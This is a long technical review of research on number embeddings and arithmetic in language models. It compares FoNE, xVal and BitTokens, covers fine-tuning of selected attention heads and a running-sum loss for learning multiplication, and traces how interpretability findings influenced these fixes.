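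In the second experiment, the researchers continued training a one-billion-parameter Llama model on 15 billion tokens of mathematical text, keeping its ordinary tokens but adding a FoNE signal to each number token. The model scored 59.00% on four-digit addition and 35.75% on five-digit addition, compared with 51.35% and 29.40% after the same training without FoNE. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, stayed at about 38%. The gains are useful, but accuracy remained far below the small models' perfect scores, and this simplified version no longer represents each number as a single token. There is still little evidence of how the full method would perform in a large model trained on general text.

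### What FoNE took from the finding

The number embeddings that Zhou and colleagues analysed in 2024 had peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. FoNE keeps 10, drops 2 and 5, and adds 100, 1,000 and higher powers of ten. Zhou and colleagues explain on their project page that they made the change because 1 and 11 have the same remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10, so those periods alone are not enough to distinguish them.

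Zhou and colleagues also tested whether adding the missing periods, 2 and 5, would help. They compared models that had circles based on 2, 5 and 10 with models that had only the circles based on 10. Both scored 100% on addition and subtraction, and their multiplication accuracy differed by 0.04 percentage points. With circles based on 5 alone, accuracy fell below 5% because digits such as 2 and 7 share a position. The test therefore showed no benefit from adding periods 2 and 5, although Zhou and colleagues suggest that these periods make pre-trained models more robust.

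FoNE copied the general idea of placing numbers on several circles, including one with a period of 10. The researchers designed the powers of ten, the single number token and the digit-by-digit decoding themselves. They could also have found sines and cosines elsewhere. The original 2017 transformer used them to encode token positions, and computer vision researchers had used them to encode coordinates. The finding clearly inspired FoNE, but the method does not depend on it.

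It is also unclear how much the circles contribute. Zhou and colleagues tried a simpler embedding that holds the digits directly, so that 567 becomes the values 5, 6 and 7. It reached 99.3% accuracy on decimal addition after 100 passes through the data, while FoNE did better after six. They attribute the gap to normalization, which rescales vectors inside the model and makes those for 888 and 999 almost alike. But the simpler embedding was also trained with a different loss, which may explain some of the gap. That loss measured the numerical distance from the correct digits instead of treating each digit as a choice among ten.

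FoNE avoids a problem that Fu and colleagues later described, in which embeddings have strong waves but the digits can't be read from them. In FoNE, for example, all whole numbers ending in 8 have exactly the same first two values.

### Single-token numbers before the finding

Researchers were calculating number embeddings years before anyone reported waves in GPT-2-XL. In 2020, Sundararaman and colleagues introduced DICE, which uses a fixed rule to place numbers on a circle so that the distance between two embeddings reflects the difference between the numbers. Zhou and colleagues say that having only one circle limits how well DICE can distinguish numbers. A single circle that covers a wide range has the same weakness that FoNE's period of 100 would have on its own.

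xVal, which Golkar and colleagues introduced in 2023, has no circles. It learns one vector for all numbers and multiplies it by the number's value, so the vector for 4 is twice as long as the vector for 2. A separate output layer predicts the answer as a continuous value.

Normalization causes trouble here too, because it gives every vector a standard length and so interferes with information stored in the length. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2026) point out in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* that xVal therefore has to squeeze all its inputs into the range from −5 to 5. If numbers up to a million share that range, neighbouring whole numbers differ by only 0.000005, which is why xVal almost never gets an exact answer, even though its estimates can be close. FoNE avoids this problem because rescaling the sine and cosine together does not change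 the angle.

### The criteria behind BitTokens

Kreitner and colleagues proposed their own single-token method, BitTokens, in October 2025 and presented it at the ICML conference in 2026. They first listed nine properties that a number encoding should have. The table gives their assessment of each method.

| Property | Requirement | xVal | FoNE | BitTokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token efficiency | One token per number | Yes | Yes | Yes |
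| Uniqueness | One encoding per value | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Structure | Encodings reflect order and distance | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scale | Covers the desired sizes and precision | No | Yes | Yes |
| Normalization | Survives rescaling | Only from −5 to 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Stability | Works with low-precision hardware formats | No | Yes | Yes |
| Continuity | Similar values have similar encodings | Yes | Yes | Not strictly |
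| Robustness | Tolerates noise in decoding | Not assessed | Yes | Yes |
| Arithmetic | Models can learn the main operations | No | Not multiplication | Yes |

BitTokens uses the binary format in which computers already store numbers, IEEE 754 double precision. The format has 64 bits: one for the sign, 11 for an exponent E and 52 for a fraction f. A positive number is

x = (1 + f) × 2^(E − 1023)

The number 18 is 1.125 × 2⁴, so the sign bit is 0, E is 1027 (10000000011 in binary) and f is 0.125 (001 followed by 49 zeros). BitTokens turns each bit into one value of the embedding, −1 for a 0 and 1 for a 1. It then appends the bits of the reciprocal, 1/18, so that the model can replace division by 18 with multiplication. To write an answer, the model predicts each bit separately.

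Because the model predicts each bit separately, the loss does not always reflect how close an answer is. If the correct answer is 7 (0111), then 8 (1000) has four wrong bits and 3 (0011) has only one, so training penalizes 8 more heavily even though it is closer to 7. Kreitner and colleagues found that models handled this in practice.

Kreitner and colleagues based their design on computer arithmetic and the practical needs of training, and drew little on interpretability. They discuss FoNE mainly as a method to improve on.

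### Why circles suit addition but not multiplication

Their main argument against FoNE is about multiplication. Circles suit addition because a model can add the two numbers' angles on each circle, as in the Clock algorithm. Each circle can therefore produce its part of the sum without information from the others, and the model doesn't need to carry until it converts the result into digits.

Multiplication has no comparable shortcut. On the circle with period 100, the angle for 18 is 64.8°. To find the last two digits of 18 × 64, you could turn by that angle 64 times. You would end at 187.2°, the position of 52, and the full product is 1,152. But the model would need the number of turns to do this, and the embedding of 64 gives it only angles.

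The alternative is to work with digits. In 18 × 64 = 1,152, the tens digit depends on 1 × 4, on 8 × 6 and on the 3 carried from 8 × 4. Kreitner and colleagues argue that a network with sinusoidal embeddings has to recover the digits of both numbers, combine them, carry, and turn the result back into angles. The higher digits of a product do need information from more than one circle, but the last digit depends only on the last digits of the factors. Their claim that every output circle needs information from several input circles is therefore too strong for whole numbers.

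They also tried encoding the logarithms of numbers, because adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the numbers. That makes multiplication easy but ordinary addition hard, and their attempts to combine the two encodings failed.

The argument implies that multiplication takes more work, but it doesn't rule out a network learning it. In the FoNE experiments, a small model multiplied four-digit numbers with 98.56% accuracy, much higher than that of a model with single-digit tokens.

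### BitTokens against FoNE

Kreitner and colleagues tested a much wider range of numbers, from about 10⁻¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ in size and with up to 15 significant digits. They trained models with 117 million parameters on six numerical tasks and ordinary text at the same time. The table shows how often the answers were exactly right.

| Method | Addition | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single digits | 96.2% | 78.4% | 51.4% |
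| Up to three digits per token | 92.6% | 29.0% | 37.9% |
| xVal | 0.2% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| FoNE | 76.7% | 16.4% | 13.6% |
| BitTokens | 97.7% | 97.8% | 98.2% |

FoNE's weak multiplication fits the theory, but its addition score does not, because sinusoidal embeddings are supposed to make addition easy. FoNE did worse at addition than both kinds of ordinary token, even when the model learned only addition. Converting angles to digits may be harder with so many digits, but Kreitner and colleagues did not test this. Each group chose its own tasks and found that its own method did best on them.

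BitTokens' lead also depends on how the models are trained. Kreitner and colleagues used a curriculum that moved from easy problems to harder ones as the model improved. They scored results from 0 to 1, roughly the share of leading digits the model got right. Without the curriculum, BitTokens' multiplication score fell from 0.991 to 0.385, below the 0.484 for single-digit tokens. A base-10 version scored 0.526 even with the curriculum. Leaving out the reciprocal cut the division score from 0.995 to 0.351.

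Representing a whole number as a single token has a more general drawback. When models had to average a list of numbers, those using single-digit tokens scored 0.965 and those using BitTokens scored 0.534. A model that writes one digit at a time gets a new round of computation for each digit, instead of having to produce the whole number in one round. This can justify the extra tokens in calculations with several steps.

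### How many tokens models spend on a calculation

Large language models can avoid this limit by writing out their reasoning before they answer. To measure how many tokens this takes, Kreitner and colleagues gave eight leading models from 2025 nine kinds of numerical problem, 500 of each. The table shows the average number of tokens per multiplication problem, for the same range of numbers as before.

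| Model | Tokens, most reasoning | Accuracy | Tokens, least reasoning | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 8,749 | 97.8% | 21 | 14.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 5,789 | 64.2% | 22 | 18.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 6,921 | 63.6% | 12 | 20.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13,698 | 27.8% | 22 | 13.6% |

GPT-5 used even more tokens to raise numbers to powers, averaging 28,086 per problem, and got only 46.8% of the answers right. Without reasoning, it got 76.6% of additions right. Zhou and colleagues got similar results when they tested five models without reasoning or tools. On 50-digit addition, accuracy ranged from 28% for Qwen3-235B to 82% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and none of the models got more than 1% of six-digit multiplications right.

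Kreitner and colleagues say a single calculation takes 5,000 to 30,000 tokens, but their own figures vary more than that. GPT-OSS-120B, one of OpenAI's open models, got 87.2% of the multiplications right with an average of 1,820 tokens, and used fewer than 3,200 on every task. The researchers told all the models not to use calculators but could not check whether the closed models did so anyway.

In ordinary use, a model can call a calculator. Kreitner and colleagues object that the model has to recognize each calculation, set it up correctly and wait for the result, and that it cannot use the numbers in its internal computation. A model with BitTokens writes about two tokens per answer, but they have tested BitTokens only at 117 million parameters. A larger model would also need rules for the precision and format of each number it writes.

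### Other sinusoidal designs

In *Prime Fourier Embeddings*, Hwang, Bae and Lee (2026) derived an embedding for modular arithmetic from harmonic analysis, which includes Fourier analysis. The embedding has a sine and cosine pair for each of several prime numbers. The Chinese remainder theorem predicts which pairs a model needs, such as those for 3 and 5 when it adds modulo 15. In their tests, removing the pairs a task needed lowered accuracy by 60 to 92 percentage points, while removing the others usually had no measurable effect.

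*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) describes a number encoder that, like FoNE, uses powers of ten as its periods, here from 0.001 to 10¹². It credits this design to Fourier-style representations. The encoder also adds signals for the number's sign and the logarithm of its size, which FoNE lacks. In one version the encoding replaces the number's tokens, as in FoNE, while in another the model receives the encoding alongside the ordinary text tokens.

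## Training repairs that followed a circuit analysis

FoNE represents numbers in a way borrowed from pre-trained models. Other researchers have studied how a model calculates and then changed its training based on what they found. One team located the attention heads that a model needs for arithmetic and trained only those. Another worked out why small transformers fail to learn multiplication and added a training signal for the quantity the models were failing to compute.

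### Locating the heads

Zhang, Wan and colleagues looked for the components that LLaMA2-7B uses to calculate in *Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation* (ICML 2024). They used 36 templates to make 10,000 addition sentences, such as "42 plus 34 is equal to", and matched them with sentences that contain no calculation, such as "42 nothing 34 is equal to".

They then replaced each head's output, one head at a time, with its output on the sentence without a calculation. Their method, path patching, holds all the other heads fixed so that the change cannot spread through them. Patching lowered the correct answer's logit by more than 5% for fewer than 5% of the heads. These heads were mostly in layers 12 to 17 (counting from 0) and attended to the numbers or the operator. From layer 17 on, the MLP layers increasingly favoured the correct answer. These results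 agree with the causal trace of GPT-J by Stolfo and colleagues, but identify single heads instead of whole attention layers.

To check the result, Zhang and colleagues disabled heads by replacing their outputs with an average. Disabling randomly chosen heads changed accuracy by no more than about 2%, but disabling the important ones cut accuracy on SVAMP, a set of simple word problems, from 34.7% to 11.8%. The model's score on the humanities part of MMLU barely changed, so the damage was fairly specific to mathematics.

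### Training 32 heads out of 1,024

Zhang and colleagues next fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B on the training data from four sets of math word problems. They updated every parameter in one version and only the 32 most important heads, about 1% of the parameters, in the other. The last two rows of the table are general tests.

| Test | Before | All parameters | 32 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 14.6% | 24.6% | 27.4% |
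| AddSub | 30.5% | 53.7% | 50.6% |
| SingleEq | 65.4% | 68.2% | 69.7% |
| SVAMP | 34.7% | 50.3% | 55.8% |
| MMLU | 46.0% | 40.5% | 46.4% |
| CSQA | 59.8% | 54.0% | 59.6% |

Training 32 heads did better than full fine-tuning on three of the four mathematical tests and avoided full fine-tuning's loss of about five points on the general tests. It was also more than three times as fast. The pattern was the same for the 13-billion-parameter version of the model.

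These results are useful, but they do not show that the researchers needed to find the right heads, because they report no comparison with fine-tuning 32 randomly chosen heads. They used random heads as a control only when disabling heads. Updating a small part of a model, whichever part it is, usually disturbs its other abilities less and can also reduce overfitting. Training eight heads raised the GSM8K score to 25.4%, slightly above full fine-tuning, and going from 32 heads to 64 brought no further gain.

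Another result gives the localization some support. When the researchers trained the 32 heads together with every MLP layer, about 4.4 billion parameters in all, the GSM8K score rose to 29.2%. So the number of trained parameters cannot by itself explain why full fine-tuning did worse. Leaving the other 992 heads unchanged may have helped, but the researchers also scaled up the gradients for the selected heads, and full fine-tuning did not include any such scaling.

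It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from better arithmetic. All four mathematical tests consist of word problems, which require the model to interpret the question before it calculates. When Zhang and colleagues repeated their search on GSM8K, four of the ten most important heads were new, and these attended mainly to text. Disabling them reduced accuracy on GSM8K by 26% but hardly affected plain arithmetic. Testing the model on plain sums before and after fine-tuning would have measured the change in arithmetic separately.

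### One important head in Llama-7B

A model may depend on a head that is not the best place to train. *Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis* (Yu and Ananiadou, 2024) provides evidence for this from the first-generation Llama-7B. Yu and Ananiadou set the parameters of each of the model's 1,024 heads to zero in turn and tested it on 1,600 two-digit problems. Average accuracy fell by 2% or less for 976 of the heads, and by 10 points or more for only three.

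| Operation | Unchanged | Without head 22 in layer 17 | Without head 19 in layer 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 96.8% | 42.9% | 92.5% |
| Subtraction | 94.4% | 72.3% | 93.2% |
| Multiplication | 56.6% | 50.5% | 51.3% |
| Division | 51.4% | 48.2% | 13.8% |

Removing the head in layer 17 hurt performance on sums without a carry about as much as on sums with one. Yu and Ananiadou infer that the head holds parameters for recalling single-digit facts such as 3 + 5 = 8, which longer sums also need. They compared each neuron's activity with and without the head. For "3+5=", the most important neuron raises the logits of "8", "eight" and "VIII", and its activity fell from 6.21 to 0.95 without the head. The head appears to activate neurons like this one, which favour particular answers, as the heuristic neurons in Llama-3-8B do.

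Yu and Ananiadou tested whether training works best in the layers that contain the model's arithmetic heads, around layers 14 to 17. They used LoRA, which leaves the model's own weights unchanged and trains small added matrices. They trained 32 copies of the model on two-digit arithmetic, each with LoRA in a different attention layer. Every copy improved on the original accuracy of 63%, but the copies with LoRA in layers 1 to 9 did best, at around 90%, and accuracy declined from layer 10 onward. Training an early layer can strengthen the signals that later heads and neurons receive, so the important heads may not need training themselves.

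Yu and Ananiadou did include a random control in another experiment. They kept only 5% of the MLP neurons in layers 17 to 31 and then trained with LoRA in layer 9. The model reached 82.3% with the neurons their analysis had picked, compared with 17.1% with the same number of random neurons. This is strong evidence that the analysis found neurons the model needs. However, the experiment was meant to shrink the model, and the smaller model did worse than the full one with the same training (89.3%).

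### Later versions of targeted training

In *Constructive Circuit Amplification*, Prakash, Ren and colleagues (2025) apply a more elaborate version of the idea to models that write out their reasoning. For each problem, they collect one correct and one incorrect solution from the same model and find the token where the incorrect one goes wrong. They then search for the attention heads and neurons that would favour the better token if their outputs were doubled, using a penalty to keep the selection small. Finally, they train only those components for 50 steps.

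They report accuracy gains of up to 11.4% on GSM-Symbolic, a set of word problems built from templates, after changing as little as 1.59% of a model's components. Scores on general tests changed little. But their training and test problems come from the same 100 templates with different details, so the gains may not extend to new kinds of problem. The method corrects reasoning more than arithmetic. In their main example, Gemma-2-9B correctly works out 67 − 38 = 29 but then goes wrong by writing "no" in a sentence about absent pupils.

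*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) found that some heads with a negligible effect in the original model became critical after training on mathematics. A search carried out before training would have missed them. For mathematical reasoning, this contradicts the assumption by Prakash and colleagues that fine-tuning mostly strengthens existing circuits. Fine-tuning only the heads identified by a circuit analysis has not become routine. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) identifies heads that support written reasoning but leaves fine-tuning only those heads to future work.

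### Why multiplication needs a running sum

In October 2025, Bai, Pres and colleagues compared a model that had learned to multiply with one that had not, and used the difference to design a new training signal (*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*).

Their reasoning starts from long multiplication. Number the digits of the two factors from the right, so that a₀ and b₀ are the units. The calculation for answer digit k is

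sₖ = the sum of all products aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k

ĉₖ = sₖ + rₖ₋₁

cₖ = ĉₖ mod 10

rₖ = ⌊ĉₖ / 10⌋

Here ĉₖ is the running sum, which adds the products in one column to the carry from the columns before. The digit to write is cₖ, and the carry rₖ is the whole-number part of ĉₖ/10. The steps for 47 × 38 are as follows.

| Answer digit | Products in the column | Carry in | Running sum | Digit written | Carry out |
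|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 7 × 8 = 56 | 0 | 56 | 6 | 5 |
| Tens | 4 × 8 + 7 × 3 = 53 | 5 | 58 | 8 | 5 |
| Hundreds | 4 × 3 = 12 | 5 | 17 | 7 | 1 |
| Thousands | None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Multiplication is harder than addition because each digit of one number is multiplied by every digit of the other. In a product of two four-digit numbers, the thousands digit depends on ten of these digit products, four in its own column and six in lower columns that affect it through carries. Bai and colleagues call these connections long-range dependencies.

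### Inside a model that multiplies

Bai and colleagues trained small transformers, with two layers and four heads per layer, on 80,800 products of four-digit numbers. All the numbers were written with their digits in reverse order. With ordinary training, the model saw only questions and answers, and it got about 81% of individual digits right but under 1% of whole answers. A larger model, with 12 layers and eight heads per layer, did no better.

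The successful model had the same two-layer design but learned through implicit chain of thought, a method that Deng and colleagues had developed earlier. At first, each training example included the intermediate steps between the question and the answer. After every pass through the data, the researchers deleted eight more tokens from the start of these steps, until none were left and the model had to do the steps internally. It answered all 1,000 test problems correctly.

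To see what each model had learned, Bai and colleagues changed one digit of a question at a time and measured the effect on every digit of the answer. In the successful model, each change affected the answer digits that should depend on it. In the other model, many of these effects on the middle digits were missing. A linear probe also recovered the running sum much more accurately from the successful model.

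The attention patterns suggest how the successful model combines the products. Each first-layer head attends to just two digits, one from each factor, and stores the result at the current position for later use. At the position of b₂, for example, one head attends to a₁ and b₁, and another to a₀ and b₂. When the model later writes the hundreds digit, second-layer heads attend to that position and to others that hold the remaining products. Bai and colleagues describe this as caching and retrieving. It lets two layers collect more products than a few heads could gather directly.

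An attention head can only average what it takes from the two digits, so its output identifies the pair but does not give their product. A later non-linear step has to multiply the digits, much as the MLP layer in the Pizza algorithm has to work from the midpoint of two numbers. Bai and colleagues did not trace this step, and they call their analysis partial.

The successful model also has Fourier features. In its final layer, the ten digits form a pentagonal prism, with the even digits on one pentagon and the odd digits on the other. Waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 account for almost all of the variation there (median R² of 0.99). The unsuccessful model showed no clear pattern. However, the repair that followed does not use these waves.

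### A training signal for the running sum

With ordinary training, the model consistently learned the first two digits it had to write and the last one early, and the third later, but never the four in between. All the remaining error came from those four, so training was correcting only those digits, but the error stopped falling. Bai and colleagues conclude that the model had settled into a partial solution that lacked the long-range connections, and that small adjustments could not move it to a better one.

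They therefore added a second loss, which asks the model to predict the running sum as it writes each digit:

L = L_LM + λ · ½ Σₕ ⅛ Σₖ (zₖʰ − ĉₖ)²

L_LM is the usual loss for predicting the next token, and λ sets the weight of the added term. The sums run over two heads h in the second layer and the eight answer digits k. The prediction zₖʰ is a linear readout of head h's output. In the 47 × 38 example, the targets would be 56, 58, 17 and 1. The readouts are needed only in training, because the model does not use them to write its answer.

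With this loss, the two-layer model reached 99% accuracy without training on written working. It learned the outer digits first, then the inner ones. It also developed a similar pattern of caching and retrieving, along with one head that attended to all the necessary digits at once.

This is better evidence for a diagnosis than Zhang and colleagues had, because the model's design, data and size stayed the same and only the missing signal was added. It shows that the model could represent a solution but ordinary training failed to find it. The UChicago Data Science Institute's article about the study, *Why Can't Powerful LLMs Learn Multiplication?*, wrongly attributes the failure to an architecture that cannot store and retrieve intermediate results, since the failing and successful models had the same architecture.

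The experiment is weaker evidence that the running sum is the right signal, because Bai and colleagues did not try an extra loss for another quantity, such as the column sums without carries. The running sum also comes from the school method, so someone could have proposed it without looking inside a model. The analysis added evidence that the successful model computes this quantity and the failing one does not.

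Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their repair is specific to multiplication. It requires the correct intermediate value for every digit of every training example, which is easy to calculate for a product but has no equivalent in most text. They expect that more general methods could teach models other long-range dependencies, but leave those methods to future work. For now the repair is mainly a test of their explanation, and they did not apply it to a pre-trained language model.

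Bai and colleagues' account of the failure may also depend on the format. With reversal and padding, Shen and colleagues' model had already mastered five-digit multiplication without written working or an extra loss, although it was larger than Bai and colleagues' two-layer models and had more training data.

### Reversal, depth and easier examples

An earlier study, *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, July 2024), had also used an analysis of multiplication to choose changes to training. It examined a one-layer transformer that multiplied a five-digit number by a single digit. The study split the task into smaller ones, such as multiplying two digits, working out a carry and adding it. The model learned these in order of difficulty, and different heads handled different parts.

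With the answer in normal order, the attention heads together covered only three neighbouring digits at a time. That is too few when a carry passes through several columns, as in 47,134 × 9 = 424,206. With the answer reversed, one head attended instead to the digit the model had just written, which contains information about the earlier columns. For a model with three heads, accuracy rose from 89.8% to 99.3%.

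When both numbers had five digits, the same design got no complete answer right in either order. It always wrote the correct units digit, but did no better than chance on the middle digits, where the most products overlap. Qiu and colleagues concluded that one layer could not hold enough intermediate results. They tried adding layers, reversing the answer, and training on more easy examples, in which the second number has only one non-zero digit.

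| Changes | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Reversed answer | 0% |
| Easier examples | 0% |
| More layers | 1.6% |
| More layers, reversed answer | 8.7% |
| More layers, easier examples | 64.9% |
| All three | 99.9% |

The last two rows may come from models of different depths. In a separate comparison, models with eight layers scored 64.9% in normal order and 99.6% in reverse, while those with 12 layers scored 79.1% and 99.9%. Reversal therefore made a large difference at both depths, but only once the other two changes were in place.

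Qiu and colleagues took one of the three changes, reversal, from Lee and colleagues and Shen and colleagues, and used their own findings to explain why it works. The other two, more layers and easier examples, follow more directly from their diagnosis, though both are common remedies that a researcher might have tried anyway. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) has since applied the same split into subtasks to addition and division.

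The two multiplication studies' results on depth may be compatible. Bai and colleagues gained nothing from 12 layers, but they used reversed numbers and no easier examples, and under those conditions Qiu and colleagues reached only 8.7%. Both studies succeeded once the model had something simpler to learn on the way to the full problem, whether easy products, written working that was gradually removed, or the running sum. This may matter more than the details of any one circuit.

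### Follow-up studies in 2026

*Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (October 2026) found a much simpler repair for small models. It trained transformers from scratch to multiply four-digit numbers without written working. With a space token between the digits, a model with 4.8 million parameters got 89% of the answers exactly right. Without the spaces it got 1%, and the middle columns again failed to improve. This independently reproduces the failure that Bai and colleagues described and shows that a change of format can remove most of it. The extra tokens may help by giving the model more positions in which to store intermediate results.

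The same study found that the successful models represent the carry into each column as an angle on a ring. Activation patching confirmed that the models use this representation. For two of the middle columns, the model first assembled the carry at a neighbouring position in the answer, which resembles the caching that Bai and colleagues found.

Adding the partial products is also the weak point when a model writes out its working. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) trained very small models to list every partial product before adding them. For 983 × 43, one model listed all six correctly, from 36,000 down to 9, but gave their sum as 43,992 instead of 42,269. The format required it to add as many as nine numbers in one step. A written running total would have split that step into smaller ones, as the extra loss of Bai and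 colleagues does inside the model.

In the models trained with spaces, the remaining wrong digits were almost always off by one, as if the carry were slightly wrong. Pre-trained models may fail differently. *Close enough?* (2026) examined Qwen3.5-2B and found that 92.7% of its wrong tens digits had the same parity as the correct digit, compared with 44.4% expected by chance. An error of one would have changed the parity, so most of these digits were off by two or more. A repair designed for a small model's carry errors might not correct them.

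## Which came first, and what influenced what

While some researchers were working out how language models add, others were making the models better at it, and a few did both. Six questions help to establish whether a finding about models' internals contributed to a particular fix:

- Did the finding appear before the fix?
- Do the inventors of the fix cite it?
- Do they give it as a reason for their design?
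- Does the design use what the finding says?
- Would someone probably have invented the fix without it?
- Who has adopted the fix?

Publication dates are only a rough guide to what influenced what, because researchers begin work months before they publish and may hear about other results early. Citations often only acknowledge related work. For example, Kreitner and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 research on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model that added 36 and 59 along two paths, when they argue that calling a calculator keeps a model from working with numbers internally. But their number format, BitTokens, comes from ordinary computer arithmetic. Researchers' stated reasons for trying an idea are stronger evidence, although they write their introductions late and may make the idea's history look tidier than it was.

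Most of FoNE's details do not depend on the finding that the waves in GPT-2-XL have periods of 2, 5 and 10. If the periods had been 3 and 7, FoNE would still have needed powers of ten to write decimal digits. But if GPT-2-XL had shown no waves at all, the same team might never have tried an embedding made of them.

Adoption is a separate matter. A fix can owe everything to a finding and still make no difference to the models people use.

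### Findings and fixes in order

The table lists the main findings and fixes by date. The answers about what would have happened anyway are estimates. The last column gives examples of models in which developers or researchers report using each fix.

| Date | Work | Type | Stated source of the idea | Uses a finding about models' internals? | Likely anyway? | Reported use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
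| February 2021 | Place-value markers | Fix | Comparison of number formats | No | Yes | Research models |
| 2022 | Single-digit tokens in PaLM | Fix | None given | No sign of it | Yes | Llama 2, Gemma 2, Qwen3 |
| 2022 | Three-digit tokens in GPT-3.5 | Fix | None given | No sign of it | Yes | GPT-4, Llama 4 |
| 2022 | Induction heads | Finding | – | – | – | – |
| January 2023 | Waves in modular addition | Finding | – | – | – | – |
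| May 2023 | Causal trace of GPT-J | Finding | – | – | – | – |
| July 2023 | Reversed answers | Fix | Addition on paper | No | Yes | Small models |
| October 2023 | Index hints | Fix | RASP-L and induction heads | Partly | Probably | Small models |
| February 2024 | Three-digit chunks from the right | Fix | Models' errors | No | Yes | Tests on GPT-4 and Llama 3 |
| May 2024 | Abacus embeddings | Fix | Aligning columns, randomized positions | No | Yes | Small models |
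| June 2024 | Waves in GPT-2-XL | Finding | – | – | – | – |
| July 2024 | Training only selected heads | Fix | Circuit analysis of LLaMA2-7B | Yes | Partly | Tests on LLaMA2 |
| October 2024 | Bag of heuristics | Finding | – | – | – | – |
| February 2025 | Helix | Finding | – | – | – | – |
| February 2025 | FoNE | Fix | Waves in pre-trained models | Partly | Probably | Models of up to 1 billion parameters |
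| October 2025 | BitTokens | Fix | Computer number format | No | Yes | Models of 117 million parameters |
| October 2025 | Running-sum loss for multiplication | Fix | Comparison of two trained models | Yes | Perhaps | Two-layer models |

Training only selected heads is rated "partly" because researchers used the circuit analysis to choose the heads, but fine-tuning a small part of a model is common.

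### Early findings about a different problem

Digit tokens, right-to-left chunks and Abacus embeddings all came before the studies that explained arithmetic in pre-trained models in terms of waves, helices and heuristics. Abacus embeddings appeared only about a week before the study of GPT-2-XL, too close for either to have shaped the other's design.

The analysis of modular addition appeared in January 2023, thirteen months before Singh and Strouse tested splitting numbers into chunks from the right and sixteen months before McLeish and colleagues published Abacus embeddings. Both teams could have drawn on it, but it would have been little help with aligning digits. The network in that study received each number as a single token, so it had no columns to line up and no chunks to match.

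The research on modular addition contributed to a later fix. In their study of GPT-2-XL, Zhou and colleagues pointed out that the model relied on a few strong waves, as the small network had. When they introduced FoNE eight months later, they cited both the research on modular addition and their own finding, and said they were building on the insight. This is the clearest example in the table of a finding that led to a fix, and it took about two years. The helix account appeared in the same month as FoNE, so it played no part.

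Even FoNE began with practical problems as well as the waves. In the ICLR 2026 version, Zhou and colleagues first describe two of these problems. A number's learned embedding reflects how often people write the number more than its mathematical properties, and tokenizers often split a number into several pieces. Engineers already knew about the second problem. The waves suggested a form for the solution.

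### Another route to the same embedding

Engineers could have reached something like FoNE without studying language models' internals. *Tokenizing Numerical and Embedding Features for LLM RecSys*, a July 2026 paper on recommender systems, shows one such route. *Tokenizing Numerical and Embedding Features for LLM RecSys* (2026) describes a system that gives a language model the prices of items a shopper has clicked on. It turns each price p into

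γ(p) = [sin(2πb₁p), cos(2πb₁p), …, sin(2πb_R p), cos(2πb_R p)]

where b₁ to b_R are chosen frequencies. A learned layer then converts these values into a vector of the size the language model uses, and another module compresses the whole sequence of prices into a few token-like vectors.

The paper credits this encoding to two computer vision papers from 2020, one by Tancik and colleagues and one by Mildenhall and colleagues. Because the paper appeared after FoNE, it doesn't prove independent invention, but their method was available more than four years before FoNE. The system's task is also easier because it only reads prices, while FoNE must also write exact numbers, which requires its digit-by-digit decoding.

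The finding in GPT-2-XL probably led to FoNE being invented sooner and gave its inventors a reason to expect that a language model could use such an embedding. The running-sum loss is a similar case, since the idea could also have come from long multiplication on paper, which includes a running sum.

### How engineering shaped the findings

The design of models also influenced the research into how they do arithmetic. Tokenizers limited the sums that researchers studied, because activation patching is simplest when a number occupies one token. The study of GPT-2-XL therefore stopped at sums of 520, and the causal trace of GPT-J stopped at 300. Fu and colleagues analysed the numbers from 0 to 999 because only those have their own tokens in Llama 3.

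Much of the evidence for waves in pre-trained models concerns numbers of one to three digits, each stored as a single token. GPT-J uses plain byte-pair encoding, according to Singh and Strouse, so which numbers had their own token was partly accidental.

Meta's switch from single-digit tokens in Llama 2 to three-digit tokens in Llama 3 had a comparable effect. Experiments that need each number to be a single token are difficult in Llama 2 for numbers above 9. Many later studies of addition used Llama 3, including the bag-of-heuristics study and the work on base-10 digit circles.

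A tokenizer can also affect which mechanism a model learns, as Fu and colleagues showed with three-digit chunks. Singh and Strouse suspect that OpenAI chose such chunks to compress text. If so, a choice made for compression may also have led models to represent numbers as waves.

Models' errors gave interpretability researchers problems to explain. Levy and Geva began with patterns in models' wrong answers, and Bai and colleagues with models' well-known failure to multiply. Singh and Strouse presented GPT-3.5's fourth-digit error as a similar puzzle. They drew a comparison with cognitive science, where researchers often treat very regular errors as signs of a systematic process. They thought the error made it less likely that the model was loosely matching each sum to similar ones in its training data.

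That inference is reasonable, but it doesn't favour a single algorithm over a bag of heuristics, because many separate rules that depend on the same chunks can also fail at the same boundary every time. The later circuit studies mostly used numbers too short to produce the error.

### What reached widely used models

Use in widely used models is well documented for single-digit and three-digit tokens. For Abacus embeddings, FoNE and BitTokens, the evidence comes from experiments.

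The public tokenizers for Gemma 2, Qwen3, Llama 4 and OpenAI's open models all split long numbers, so these models cannot be using the full versions of FoNE or BitTokens. A tokenizer alone cannot rule out Abacus embeddings, or the version of FoNE that adds a signal to ordinary number tokens. Companies disclose less about their closed models, and if a company doesn't mention a method, that is not evidence that it has rejected it.

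The experiments leave developers much to work out. McLeish and colleagues did not test Abacus embeddings on ordinary language. Kreitner and colleagues say they do not fully explain how to put BitTokens into a production model, which might need separate tokens for whole numbers and decimals.

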